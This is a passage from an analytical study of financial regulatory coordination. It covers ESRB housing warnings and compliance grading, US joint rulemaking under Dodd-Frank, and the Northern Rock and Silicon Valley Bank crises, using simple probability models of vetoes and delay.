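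A country that receives a recommendation must tell the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission what it has done, and justify any inaction. De Nederlandsche Bank (2021), the Dutch central bank, filed its report on part of the Dutch recommendation 28 months after the General Board adopted it. The ESRB then grades the responses, which can also take years. The summary compliance report for a December 2015 recommendation on capital buffers for lending outside the EU appeared only in May 2022 (ESRB, 2025).

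The Unassuming Economist (2022), a blog on housing economics, summarised the February 2022 assessment. Of the six countries with recommendations, Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden still had high vulnerabilities, while Belgium and Finland had medium ones. A country can therefore respond to every step of the procedure and remain exposed. This does not prove that the recommendations failed, since household debt falls slowly and the risks might have grown further without them.

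### Dividends in the pandemic

The ESRB can move faster in an emergency, but it was still slower than the ECB in 2020. On 27 March, the ECB recommended that the banks it supervises pay no dividends until at least 1 October, so that they would keep capital to absorb losses and continue lending. The ESRB adopted its own recommendation on 27 May, 61 days later.

The two recommendations differed in scope. The ECB addressed banks under its own supervision, mainly in the euro area. The ESRB covered the whole EU and asked national and European authorities to restrain insurers, some investment firms and clearing houses as well as banks. Its recommendation also covered share buybacks and bonuses, and the restrictions were to last until at least 1 January 2021. It takes longer to agree on a text that covers so many kinds of firm in countries with different company laws.

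Scope explains only part of the gap. The EU's banking and insurance authorities, whose chairs both vote on the General Board, had publicly called for restraint by 2 April, so both industries knew the main idea almost eight weeks before the ESRB acted. The ESRB's chair, Christine Lagarde, did not need persuading either, since she also headed the ECB. The ESRB may have seen less urgency once the sectoral authorities had spoken. If so, its contribution was to close gaps between sectors and countries. In July the ECB extended its own restriction to 1 January 2021, the date the ESRB had already chosen.

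### How often authorities follow the advice

The ESRB says that act or explain works well. Across 24 recommendations that it had assessed, it gave these grades:

| Grade | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Complied | 61% |
| Largely complied | 16% |
| Partially complied | 3% |
| Did not act, but explained why adequately | 20% |

It found only one case of non-compliance, which concerned the risk that sudden demands for collateral would leave firms short of cash.

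These figures probably overstate the ESRB's influence on reluctant countries. The calculation gives every grade for every recipient the same weight, but a recommendation may have between one and 90 recipients. If 80 of 90 authorities followed a general recommendation on data, and ten countries each ignored a recommendation addressed to them alone, the compliance rate would be 80%, even though ten of the 11 recommendations had achieved nothing. The ESRB also judges the responses to its own advice, and many of the authorities it grades are its members.

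The record on housing is more informative because each warning named a country. Between 2016 and 2021 the ESRB warned 18 countries about housing, and all of them tightened their policies. It later judged the measures sufficient in eight and inadequate in ten. Eight of those ten then received recommendations, and the General Board planned to reassess Bulgaria and Croatia in early 2025. Some of the 18 would presumably have tightened without a warning as their housing markets heated up.

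The published grades may also miss some of the ESRB's influence. An authority that expects a recommendation may act early to avoid one. An authority facing political opposition at home may welcome outside pressure, much as the SEC chair in the American case used the council against her own commission. Both effects are plausible but hard to test, because there is no record of a recommendation that never had to be issued.

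### The case for a large membership

The ESRB review concedes that 37 voters create "obvious challenges for decision-making", but it regards the broad membership as one of the ESRB's main strengths and sees no reason to change it. The ESRB has no binding powers, so it must convince the authorities that do. A central bank governor who has helped write a recommendation will find it harder to ignore at home, and national authorities know things about their own markets that a small body in Frankfurt would miss. Majority voting prevents any one country from blocking a warning about itself, and the secretariat is supposed to counter members' bias towards their own countries.

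Gathering information does not require 37 votes, since the technical committee already collects the views of every authority. Securing commitment is a stronger reason for having so many votes, but it applies only if the people who vote are the people who must act. The ESRB addressed the 2016 warnings to government ministers, who have no seat on the General Board, because the remedies might go beyond the powers of financial authorities. In Luxembourg, for example, the central bank governor's support could not replace a vote in parliament.

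Excluding ministers protects the ESRB from governments that do not want warnings about their housing booms. A body that included finance ministers would have more power to carry out its advice, but it might give less advice.

### Reviews and reform proposals

EU lawmakers have so far enlarged the ESRB's membership. The Commission reported on the ESRB's mission and organisation in August 2014, according to Parltrack, a database of EU legislation. The amendments that followed in December 2019 gave non-voting seats to the ECB's banking supervisors and the authority that handles failing banks. They also required the Commission to report again by the end of 2024 and to consider alternative models for the ESRB.

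The insiders' review contributed to that second exercise. It proposed automatic access to supervisory data, stress tests of the whole financial system, and a fixed five-year term for the head of the secretariat. Finadium's *ESRB calls for stablecoin scrutiny, flags NBFI risk analysis* reported that the General Board later agreed on its response and particularly emphasized better risk assessment and a system-wide approach to policy. The European Parliament (2026) has also called for more data-sharing and the capacity to run system-wide stress tests.

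A 2025 amendment to the ESRB's regulation requires it to share information it holds when another authority legally entitled to it asks, and to report by November 2027 on the remaining legal obstacles to sharing. The ESRB must still justify its own requests for data on individual firms.

In December 2025 the ESRB asked the Commission to drop or simplify about 30 of the roughly 90 tasks that other EU laws assign to it, such as advising on technical standards. It expected this to free about two full-time staff, which would help its small secretariat but would hardly change how quickly the General Board decides.

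An ECB proposal bears more directly on who is responsible for what. Several authorities now set parts of the capital that banks must hold, so the ECB wants a European mechanism to look at the overall level. Bion reported in *European Commission postpones presentation of proposals for simplifying banking prudential rules* that the Commission's own proposals on bank rules would not come until the second half of 2026.

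### Who answers for a warning

The General Board could warn countries about housing risks, and national governments, regulators and parliaments could impose limits. It decided on the warnings in September 2016, and each country then decided on its own measures. The General Board is therefore responsible if a warning was late, and the national authorities if the response was weak.

The ESRB's chair answers to the European Parliament at a public hearing at least once a year, separate from the hearings on monetary policy. The chair also holds confidential talks at least twice a year with the leaders of Parliament's economic committee. According to Delano's *Lux warned over vulnerable property market*, Mario Draghi, the chair in 2016, presented the housing report to a parliamentary committee. But members' individual positions stay secret, and the General Board may publish an account of its discussions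 only if readers cannot identify who said what.

Secrecy matters more because a member can vote on a recommendation and also lead an institution that must report on it. Klaas Knot was a voting member of the General Board while he headed the Dutch central bank, which had to report on the recommendation addressed to the Netherlands. The public cannot know whether he supported it.

If a country's explanation is inadequate, the ESRB can inform the European Parliament and the Council, and Parliament can invite the chair to discuss a published case. Neither the ESRB nor Parliament can penalise the minister responsible. A national parliament can, and a published warning gives it evidence, but only if people read the warning. The ESRB counted an average of 354 external views for its quarterly press releases, compared with 7,077 for one edition of the ECB's *Financial Stability Review*. These counts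 exclude readers who declined cookies, but the difference is too large to disregard for that reason.

Responsibility for the 33 months between the housing warnings and the recommendations is harder to assign. The regulation requires each recommendation to set a timetable for the authorities that receive it, but it sets no deadline for the General Board to decide whether a warning has worked.

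## American rules that several agencies must write together

The ESRB's General Board had no deadline for following up its housing warnings, but American experience suggests that a deadline alone might have changed little. According to Gersen's *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (2014), the Dodd-Frank Act set more deadlines for agencies than Congress had set in all of the 1990s, and agencies missed the overwhelming majority of the Act's deadlines. One rule the Act required, which six agencies must write together, was due in 2011 and has still not appeared.

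In joint rulemaking, several agencies adopt the same rule, or coordinated versions of it, each by its own vote. They normally publish a draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and take public comments before adopting a final text. When the law requires the agencies to act jointly, each can veto the rule by withholding its consent.

Rules that several American agencies must write together are uncommon. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) reports 139 among the 3,572 rules of 2010, or 3.9%. Agencies share power much more often. The average law delegates to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, and most policymaking between agencies is voluntary.

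The agencies also collaborated voluntarily on the most successful joint rule that Freeman and Rossi describe. In May 2009, President Obama announced that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) would together set standards for cars' greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy. They published the final rule a year later. Their staff often met daily, partly because the two agencies worked under different statutes. For example, a carmaker could pay a fine instead of meeting NHTSA's standard, but not the EPA's.

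This case had advantages that financial rules often lack. Both agencies answered directly to the president, and the major carmakers had promised not to sue. Freeman worked on several of the examples in the article as a White House adviser, so the article's favourable account comes partly from a participant.

### The Volcker Rule

Section 619 of Dodd-Frank, the Volcker Rule, bars banks from short-term trading in securities, derivatives and commodity futures for their own account. Five agencies wrote the detailed rules, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rules implementing the Volcker rule* (2013). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) regulate banks, while the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulate markets. The Act required the bank regulators to write their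 part jointly, and the SEC and CFTC to coordinate with them and keep their own versions comparable.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 21 July 2010 | Dodd-Frank becomes law |
| January 2011 | The FSOC publishes a required study, which starts a nine-month deadline |
| October 2011 | Four agencies propose a rule as the deadline expires |
| January 2012 | The CFTC proposes its version |
| 21 July 2012 | The ban takes effect under the Act, without final rules |
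| 10 December 2013 | The five agencies issue final rules |

The agencies took almost 41 months to write the rule and finished about 26 months late. Each agency still had to make its own decision on the final version. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, opened the Fed's meeting by noting that several other agencies were considering the final rule the same day.

Much of the dispute was about how to distinguish forbidden trading from two activities that the Act allows. A bank may buy bonds to sell to customers (market-making) or to offset a risk elsewhere in its business (hedging). The same purchase can look like market-making, hedging or a forbidden bet. A bank supervisor may worry mainly about the bank's losses if the purchase is a bet, while a market regulator may worry mainly about whether customers will still find someone to trade with.

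It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from coordination, because agencies missed most of their Dodd-Frank deadlines and this rule would have been difficult for a single agency too. The agencies also left some coordination unfinished. Mondaq's *Final Regulation Implementing the Volcker Rule* pointed out that the final text did not settle how several regulators would supervise and enforce the rule at one complex bank.

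### Incentive pay under section 956

Section 956 of the same Act covers bonuses and other incentive pay at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. It requires six agencies to prohibit arrangements that encourage inappropriate risks and to make institutions disclose how their arrangements work. The six are the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the SEC, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA). Congress gave them nine months, until April 2011.

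All six agencies proposed a rule on 14 April 2011, a week before the deadline, and a revised version in 2016, according to the SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016). Neither version became final. On 6 May 2024 the FDIC, OCC and FHFA proposed the 2016 text again with some new questions and alternatives, according to the NCUA's *Agencies Issue Proposal Incentive-Based Compensation*. The NCUA joined them in July, according to Reg Report's *Incentive-based pay proposal issued by credit union regulator* (2024), but the Federal Reserve and the SEC had still not done so.

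Four of the six agencies had agreed on a text for the incentive-based compensation rule. Without the other two, they could not publish the draft in the Federal Register or open a formal comment period. Under the Act, they could only collect informal comments, and the law firm Venable called the rule "quasi-proposed" in *Irregular Time* (2024). A&O Shearman's *Proposed Rule targets incentive-based compensation arrangements at covered financial institutions* reports that the SEC had at least put the subject on its agenda, while the Federal Reserve had given no sign that it intended to adopt the proposal.

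The public record shows no final rule under section 956 by late 2026, more than 15 years after the deadline. In November 2026 the SEC proposed simplifying what companies must disclose about executive pay, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes New Executive Comp Disclosure Rules* (2026). Those disclosure rules are separate from section 956, but the proposal does not suggest that the SEC wants to regulate pay more strictly.

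The 2024 draft made it easier to see which agencies were holding back. An FDIC staff memo, cited by Mayer Brown (2024), stated that the Federal Reserve and the SEC had not joined. All six agencies had joined the 2016 proposal, so its failure did not show which of them was responsible. But section 956 does not require an agency to explain why it stays out, so identifying the missing agencies in 2024 did not make them answerable to anyone.

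### Why the number of agencies explains little

If each agency independently agrees to a text with probability 0.9, five agencies all agree 59% of the time and six agree 53% of the time. The sixth agency therefore explains little of the difference between the Volcker Rule and section 956. A single reluctant agency matters much more. If one of the six agrees with probability 0.2 and the others each agree with probability 0.9, the chance of a rule falls to 12%.

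The history of section 956 also fits persistent reluctance better than bad luck. If three independent attempts each had a 53% chance of success, at least one would succeed 90% of the time.

As on the FSOC, the agencies' votes are not really independent, because the president appoints most of their heads. A 2025 executive order also requires independent agencies to submit their rules to the White House before publication, according to Winston Taylor's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026). Agencies can therefore change direction together. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* describes how the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly proposed lighter capital rules in 2026 to replace the stricter ones they had proposed in 2023.

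A shared president makes agreement more likely, but the agencies then have to finish before that president leaves office. The agencies finished the Volcker Rule within 41 months, all under one president, whereas the 2016 and 2024 pay proposals came in the last year of a presidency. The president's influence also has limits, since only four of the six agencies acted in 2024.

Agencies can finish a mandatory joint rule on a less contentious subject, though not necessarily faster. According to Mondaq's *US Regulators Finalize Data Standards To Implement The Financial Data Transparency Act*, a December 2022 law required several financial regulators to set common data standards, which they proposed in 2024 and approved by June 2026. That took about as long as the Volcker Rule did.

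### The case for a second agency

The modern defence of overlapping mandates starts with the political scientist Martin Landau. In a 1969 article, he described an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Engineers call such spare capacity redundancy, and Landau thought public administration needed it too. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his argument that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. Heimann (1993) built on this work in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, which examined how far NASA's organisation had contributed to the loss of the space shuttle.

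Freeman and Rossi give the example of offshore drilling, where the Coast Guard may still find a fault during an inspection if the main regulator fails to enforce its safety standards.

The benefit of involving a second agency depends on whether each agency can act alone. Suppose two agencies each recognise a dangerous practice 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If either can stop it alone, they stop it 96% of the time. If both must agree, they stop it only 64% of the time. But requiring both to agree also reduces false alarms. If each would wrongly condemn a safe practice 10% of the time, the practice is banned 19% of the time when either can act alone and 1% when both must agree.

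Joint rulemaking requires every agency's consent, so it protects well against bad rules but not at all against an agency that fails to act. Landau's airliner is a poor argument for it, because the pilot could use the other controls without the rudder, whereas agencies cannot issue a joint rule if one of them does not act.

Adding a second agency may not increase enforcement, even when each agency can act alone. Under parts of Dodd-Frank, either the SEC or the CFTC may enforce the other's rules. Gersen warns that each may hold back in the hope that the other will bear the cost. If a single agency would enforce a rule 80% of the time, but each of two would do so only 40% of the time, the rule would be enforced 64% of the time. Each would have to act about 55% of the time to match the single agency.

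Overlap should also make it harder for an industry to capture its regulators, or win them over to its own interests, because it has to persuade more of them. If an industry has a 20% chance of capturing any given agency, it has only a 4% chance of capturing both of two agencies. But vetoes also reverse this advantage, because the industry then needs to capture only one agency to block a rule. If six agencies each hold a veto, it has a 74% chance of capturing at least one. Freeman and Rossi acknowledge this danger but expect coordination to reduce it, since a stronger agency can support a weaker one when the two have publicly committed to the same position.

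### Duplicated work and shifted blame

Gersen lists other drawbacks of overlap, including duplicated monitoring, the expense of coordination and conflicts that courts may have to settle. Freeman and Rossi reply that the fair comparison is with agencies that share a field and do not coordinate. Compared with those agencies, ones that spend time on a joint rule can spare themselves and firms from sorting out conflicting requirements later. This argument supports coordination where agencies already share power, but it does not establish that Congress should have divided the power.

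There are also reasons to divide authority among agencies. Several agencies together may know more than one agency alone, and Congress can encourage them to compete by threatening to take powers away from those that neglect their work. That threat may be weak, however, because agencies often avoid new responsibilities, as Gersen notes, citing the political scientist James Q. Wilson.

Shared power also creates the problem of many hands, in which each agency can blame the others for a failure. Freeman and Rossi point out that members of Congress can likewise claim credit for popular decisions and blame agencies that their own committees do not oversee. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, adds that statutes requiring agencies to coordinate may make those agencies less clearly accountable to the president and more independent of him.

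Responsibility is less clear when agencies fail to produce a joint rule than when they complete one. Each agency has openly adopted a completed rule, the public has had a chance to comment on it, and a court can usually review it.

### Lead agencies, agreements, tie-breakers and fallbacks

Appointing a lead agency mainly reduces duplicated work. Nine federal agencies did this for electricity transmission projects, replacing a series of separate reviews with a coordinated process and a single environmental record. A lead agency can prepare one draft and keep to a timetable, but it cannot consent on another agency's behalf.

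The nine agencies made this arrangement in a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on how agencies will divide or share work. Such agreements are quicker to make than joint rules, and agencies can hold each other to them. But many are unpublished, and they often escape public comment and court review. Freeman and Rossi therefore want to make them more visible. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises on agency procedure, has also recommended ways to improve interagency agreements and joint rulemaking.

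A tie-breaker goes further by giving somebody the power to settle a disagreement. Freeman and Rossi saw the FSOC as an arbiter for financial regulators, but its recommendations on disputes over jurisdiction are not binding, and the Treasury Secretary can coordinate the agencies' work but cannot vote on their behalf. Courts sometimes settle disputes afterwards. In 1991 the Supreme Court followed the Labor Secretary's reading of workplace safety law over that of a separate review commission. Gersen worries that a court may favour a different agency from the one Congress would have chosen. A court also needs a decision to review, and the agencies have not yet produced one under section 956.

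A fallback rule determines what happens if agencies fail to agree. The Volcker Rule had a partial one, because the ban took effect in July 2012 whether or not the agencies had finished. Banks still had time to comply, but they faced a prohibition without details, so even opponents of a strict rule had some reason to want a final text. Under section 956, if the agencies do nothing, pay practices can continue as before. This difference may matter more than the number of agencies, although two cases are too few to prove it.

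Congress could add a stronger fallback to section 956. If the six agencies missed a new deadline, any four could adopt the rule for the firms they supervise. If each agency agrees with probability 0.9, as in the earlier example, at least four of the six would agree 98% of the time. Four had agreed by July 2024, so under this fallback they could have gone ahead with a formal proposal.

In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC showed how such a partial rule might work. They jointly defined the "unsafe or unsound" practices for which they can penalise a bank, while the Federal Reserve stayed out and adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine "Unsafe Or Unsound Practices"* (2026). No law required the three agencies to act together, so the OCC and FDIC could proceed without the Federal Reserve.

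The Federal Reserve and the SEC might not adopt comparable limits on pay. Firms under the other four agencies would then face limits that their competitors did not, and some might try to move to a more lenient regulator.

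## Northern Rock in 2007 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have spent more than 15 years on the joint rule about bankers' pay. In March 2023, they and the Treasury Secretary agreed over a single weekend to protect every depositor of Silicon Valley Bank, a failed lender to technology companies. Yet the Federal Reserve had been listing the bank's weaknesses for more than a year without making it correct them. In 2007, Britain's authorities had a month's warning that the mortgage bank Northern Rock might run out of money, but were still unprepared when its customers began queuing to withdraw their money.

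### Three authorities and one mortgage bank

Northern Rock had assets of £101 billion at the end of 2006, but customer deposits covered only 31% of its lending. At the other nine of Britain's ten largest banks and building societies, that share ranged from 49% to 113% (Milne and Wood, 2008, *Shattered on the Rock?*). Northern Rock raised most of the rest by borrowing from financial firms and selling investors securities backed by its mortgages. Because these securities kept maturing, it had to keep selling new ones. The next sale, of about £5 billion, was due on 17 September 2007.

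Three bodies, known as the Tripartite Authorities, shared responsibility for financial stability under a memorandum of understanding.

| Authority | Main duty | What it could do about Northern Rock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial Services Authority (FSA) | Supervise individual banks | Demand safer funding and tougher stress tests |
| Bank of England | Protect the stability of the whole system | Lend in an emergency, with the Treasury's authorisation |
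| Treasury | Protect public money and propose laws | Authorise support and guarantee deposits |

The FSA could have acted before the crisis without asking the Bank of England or the Treasury. In April 2007 the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* identified banks' growing dependence on market funding as a risk, and the FSA had published similar warnings. But on 29 June the FSA approved Northern Rock's use of its own models to calculate how much capital it needed. This cut the risk weight on its home loans from 50% to 15%. At the 8% minimum capital ratio, the capital required for £100 of mortgages fell from £4 to £1.20. A month later, Northern Rock raised its interim dividend by 30.3%.

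The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, later told Parliament that in July his staff had been very unhappy with Northern Rock's stress tests and had asked for new ones on its access to cash. The bank's chief executive, Adam Applegarth, remembered the request as mainly about credit losses, such as those from a 40% fall in house prices. In January 2008, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in its *Fifth Report*, usually known as "The run on the Rock", that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty". No other authority could veto the FSA's supervisory decisions, so the number of authorities does not explain this failure.

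The three authorities share the blame for not settling how to handle a large insolvent firm, or who would do it. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), crisis exercises they ran from 2004 showed that they had not done so. The Treasury did not make the problem a priority while the economy was doing well, a clear case of inaction bias. It began a project in early 2007 and planned to consult the public that autumn.

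### The month before the run

The markets where Northern Rock raised funding froze on 9 August 2007. Milne and Wood reconstructed the next five weeks from evidence given to Parliament.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 10 August | The FSA contacts firms that may be at risk |
| 13 August | Northern Rock warns the FSA that it will be in difficulty if the freeze continues |
| 14 August | Deputies from the three authorities discuss the bank, and the Governor of the Bank of England hears of it |
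| 15 August | The FSA and Treasury discuss the bank in more detail, and the Chancellor learns of the problem |
| 16 August | Northern Rock's chairman discusses possible emergency support with the Governor |
| 29 August | The FSA's chairman writes to the Chancellor about "quite substantial problems" |
| 3 September | The heads of the three authorities meet |
| 10 September | The search for a buyer ends |
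| 13 September | Rumours spread, and the BBC reports the support that evening |
| 14 September | The Chancellor's authorisation of the loan becomes public at 7 am |
| 17 September | The Chancellor announces a guarantee of deposits after 5 pm |

The Chancellor, who could authorise support, learned of Northern Rock's warning within two days. But the heads of the three authorities did not meet until three weeks after the warning, and the loan came after 32 days.

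The authorities spent some of that time considering alternatives. One large high street bank was interested in buying Northern Rock but wanted to borrow about £30 billion from the Bank of England for two years at a normal commercial rate. The Governor, Mervyn King, advised against the loan, and the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, agreed. They had legal advice that it would count as state aid under European law, and they thought they would have to offer the same terms to other bidders. King also argued that stock market rules on takeovers made it impossible to sell a listed bank over a weekend.

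Applegarth disagreed. He thought that announcing an offer from a well-known bank would have been enough to prevent a run, even though completing the deal would have taken longer. Nobody can test this, because no firm offer arrived. Milne and Wood considered it very unlikely that more general lending to the money markets, which several banks had requested, would have saved Northern Rock either. The 32 days therefore reflect more than coordination problems, because a single authority might also have tried to find a buyer first.

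The last few days are harder to defend. By 10 September it was clear that Northern Rock needed the loan, and by the 11th that the authorities would have to announce it. They planned the announcement for Monday 17 September, partly to give the bank time to increase its website's capacity. When rumours began on the 13th, the deputies moved the announcement to the next morning, but the BBC reported the loan first. The Treasury Committee thought the authorities and the bank should have finished the arrangements "within hours rather than days".

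The authorities also had no deposit guarantee ready. Depositors were fully insured only up to £2,000, so once a run began, it was rational for people with larger savings to join it. Sir John Gieve, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that officials knew the announcement might frighten depositors but did not think the risk overwhelming. Sants had only a "vague recollection" of anyone mentioning a guarantee. The heads of the three authorities first discussed one on Sunday 16 September and did not settle the terms until after the markets closed on Monday. By then customers had withdrawn about £4.6 billion.

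### Who was in charge

The Treasury Committee found that the Tripartite arrangements "lack a clear leadership structure", while the National Audit Office found that the Treasury alone was responsible for deciding what served taxpayers best. These findings are compatible because they concern different decisions. The Treasury clearly had the final say on public money, but none of the three bodies had a clear duty to prepare for a bank's failure, or the authority to make the other two prepare. The lack of leadership therefore did most harm before anyone had to make the final decision.

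The Bank of England's view changed within months. Its minutes for 12 September 2007, the day before the news leaked, record that its executives believed events had proved the "sense and strength" of the arrangements. According to the Chartered Management Institute's *BoE management was ill prepared for economic crisis, minutes show*, the Governor soon told the Bank's directors that the arrangements were not workable enough. Financial Reporter's *BoE admit crisis failures* recounts that the Bank described the three authorities' crisis roles as "ill-defined" when it published those minutes years later.

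According to the hearing dates listed by the UK Parliament, the Treasury Committee questioned the Governor on 20 September, three days after the guarantee, then the FSA's leaders on 9 October and Northern Rock's directors a week later. It questioned the Chancellor, the Bank and the FSA twice each. In Bovens's terms, it could hold each authority to account for its own contribution.

But some of the authorities' dealings with each other remained hidden from MPs. In August the FSA had passed on the banks' request for more central bank lending, and the committee asked whether the FSA had supported it. The FSA refused to answer because it considered conversations among the three authorities private. MPs therefore knew that the Bank of England had rejected the request, but not whether the FSA had argued for it.

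Milne and Wood's account relies on the same hearings as the committee's findings, and Geoffrey Wood was the committee's specialist adviser, so the account is not a fully independent check on those findings. The National Audit Office reviewed the Treasury's work separately, but the causes of the bank's difficulties and the FSA's supervision were outside its remit.

The committee wanted to keep the Tripartite arrangements but recommended giving one authority the new powers to deal with failing banks, along with a fund to protect deposits. It did not want that authority to be the FSA, because it valued some "creative tension" between the supervisor and the body that would step in if supervision failed. It proposed a new deputy governor at the Bank to lead this work.

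### The missing legal power

The government took Northern Rock into public ownership on 22 February 2008, 161 days after announcing the loan. It had few good alternatives in the meantime. British law treated a failed bank like any other insolvent company, so depositors might have lost access to their money for months. An orderly wind-down was impractical because Northern Rock closed accounts by hand and estimated that repaying everyone would take 10 to 12 weeks, with errors in a quarter of cases.

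The government also had no law allowing it to take over the bank. Treasury officials began working on public ownership in September 2007, but the department preferred a private sale and let the company run the search for a buyer. Buyers could not raise the money, and Parliament did not pass the Banking (Special Provisions) Act until February 2008. The decision came just before the March deadline for the Treasury to submit a plan under the European Commission's state aid rules.

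When Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage bank, ran into trouble in September 2008, the same three authorities were in charge, but the Treasury acted quickly. The National Audit Office called the new legal powers "crucial" to this. The case shows that three bodies could act quickly once one of them had a suitable power, although the comparison is imperfect because the authorities had been watching Bradford & Bingley, had worked through the options for Northern Rock and could by then see how bad the financial crisis was. The Treasury had known about gaps in the law since the 2004 exercises, according to the UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). A permanent regime for failing banks became law only in February 2009.

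### The Financial Policy Committee

The Banking Act 2009 gave the Bank of England permanent powers to transfer a failing bank to a buyer or wind it down. The Financial Services Act 2012 then abolished the FSA, returned bank supervision to the Bank and gave the Financial Policy Committee its legal basis. The committee looks for risks across the financial system and can recommend action to regulators or, for some tools, direct them to act.

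The committee has 12 voting members. Six are senior Bank officials, including the Governor, who chairs it. Five are external members, and the last is the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, which took over the FSA's work on consumers and markets. A thirteenth member, from the Treasury, can speak but not vote. Only one voter therefore leads a separate agency, and the Treasury cannot block a decision as it could in 2007.

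By law, the committee must seek consensus where possible, and otherwise it decides by majority. In the delay model used earlier, a committee of 12 takes 0.82T to reach a bare majority of seven and 3.10T to reach unanimity. As at the ESRB, the option of a vote limits how long one member can delay a decision.

The committee publishes a record of each meeting within six weeks and a *Financial Stability Report* twice a year. Its members also appear before the Treasury Committee, so Parliament can ask about a risk before it causes a crisis. But when members reach consensus, the record mostly presents a collective view and may not show who resisted a measure.

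If another bank got into trouble as Northern Rock did, supervisors inside the Bank of England would handle its early problems. If it failed, the Bank of England would decide how to resolve it, and the Treasury would still control public money. The reforms put one authority more clearly in the lead, where three had shared responsibility. The new Financial Policy Committee would not manage the failing bank itself, but would work at an earlier stage to notice dangerous patterns across many firms.

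### Slow supervision at Silicon Valley Bank

Far fewer authorities oversaw Silicon Valley Bank as its problems built up. California had chartered the bank and supervised it alongside the Federal Reserve, the primary federal supervisor of both the bank and its holding company. Either supervisor could have taken enforcement action without the other's consent.

Many of Silicon Valley Bank's customers were young technology companies with balances far above the $250,000 that federal insurance covers. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a Senate committee how his staff had responded.

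| Date | Supervisory step |
| --- | --- |
| Late 2021 | Six findings on how the bank would cope with a shortage of cash |
| May 2022 | Three findings on weak oversight by the board, risk management and internal audit |
| Summer 2022 | Management rating lowered to "fair" |
| October 2022 | Supervisors tell senior managers they are concerned about interest rate risk |
| November 2022 | Formal finding on interest rate risk |
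| February 2023 | Staff brief the Federal Reserve's board on banks exposed to rising rates, including this one |

Supervisors use findings to tell a bank to correct problems, but a finding is not an enforceable order. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. More than a year after the first warnings about its access to cash, supervisors had still not issued an enforceable order.

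The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own conduct on 28 April, 46 days after announcing it. The Fed first blamed Silicon Valley Bank's directors and managers. It also found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not done enough once they identified problems. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* summarised the second criticism as acting too slowly after the problems became clear.

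The review also blamed a change in supervisory policy. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog counted this among the review's most interesting conclusions, but also "the most nebulous". Barr wrote that the change had impeded supervision, partly by lowering standards. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Even when no outside body has a veto, an agency that requires more evidence can delay a decision much as a committee does when it needs more votes.

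This self-assessment gave Barr access to confidential supervisory records but left the Federal Reserve to judge itself. Barr had taken office in July 2022, so the policy he criticised was largely his predecessor's. Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023) notes that in his cover letter he separated changes the Federal Reserve had already begun from those it still needed to make. California's regulator published its own report on 8 May and also concluded that regulators had not made the bank correct its weaknesses quickly enough.

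### Three consents in a weekend

On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California closed the bank on Friday and appointed the FDIC to take charge. Normally, the FDIC must resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which can leave customers with losses on deposits above the insured limit.

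The systemic risk exception allows the FDIC to set this rule aside if following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. It requires three separate consents:

- at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend it;
- at least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors must recommend it;
- the Treasury Secretary must approve it after consulting the President.

On Sunday 12 March, Secretary Janet Yellen approved exceptions for Silicon Valley Bank and for Signature Bank in New York, which had failed that day. Customers of both banks could use all their money on Monday.

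The decision needed Yellen's consent and two-thirds of each board, which meant four of the FDIC's five members at the time and four of the Federal Reserve's six. At least nine of the 12 people involved therefore had to agree. If each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance of getting all three consents would be 81%, compared with 28% if all 12 had a veto. Under the two-thirds rule, no single board member could block the decision. Both boards voted unanimously.

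In the delay model, the expected wait for the three consents is 1.73T, compared with T for one person acting alone, where T is the average time each person needs to become ready. If T is 30 days, the decision takes 52 days on average. If T is 12 hours, it takes about 21 hours. The emergency mattered much more than the number of consents because it reduced T. Yellen, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve also had the same news and the same Monday morning deadline, so they were likely to become ready at about the same time.

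The US authorities also had a legal instrument ready, the systemic risk exception, which Congress created in 1991 and which they had used in the 2008 crisis. Unlike the British authorities in 2007, they did not have to invent a guarantee or ask for a new law.

| Decision | Fixed deadline | Legal power ready | Obvious emergency | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northern Rock loan | 17 September | Yes | Only near the end | 32 days from the bank's warning |
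| Northern Rock deposit guarantee | Monday's market opening, which they missed | Terms not prepared | Yes | 4 days from the start of the run |
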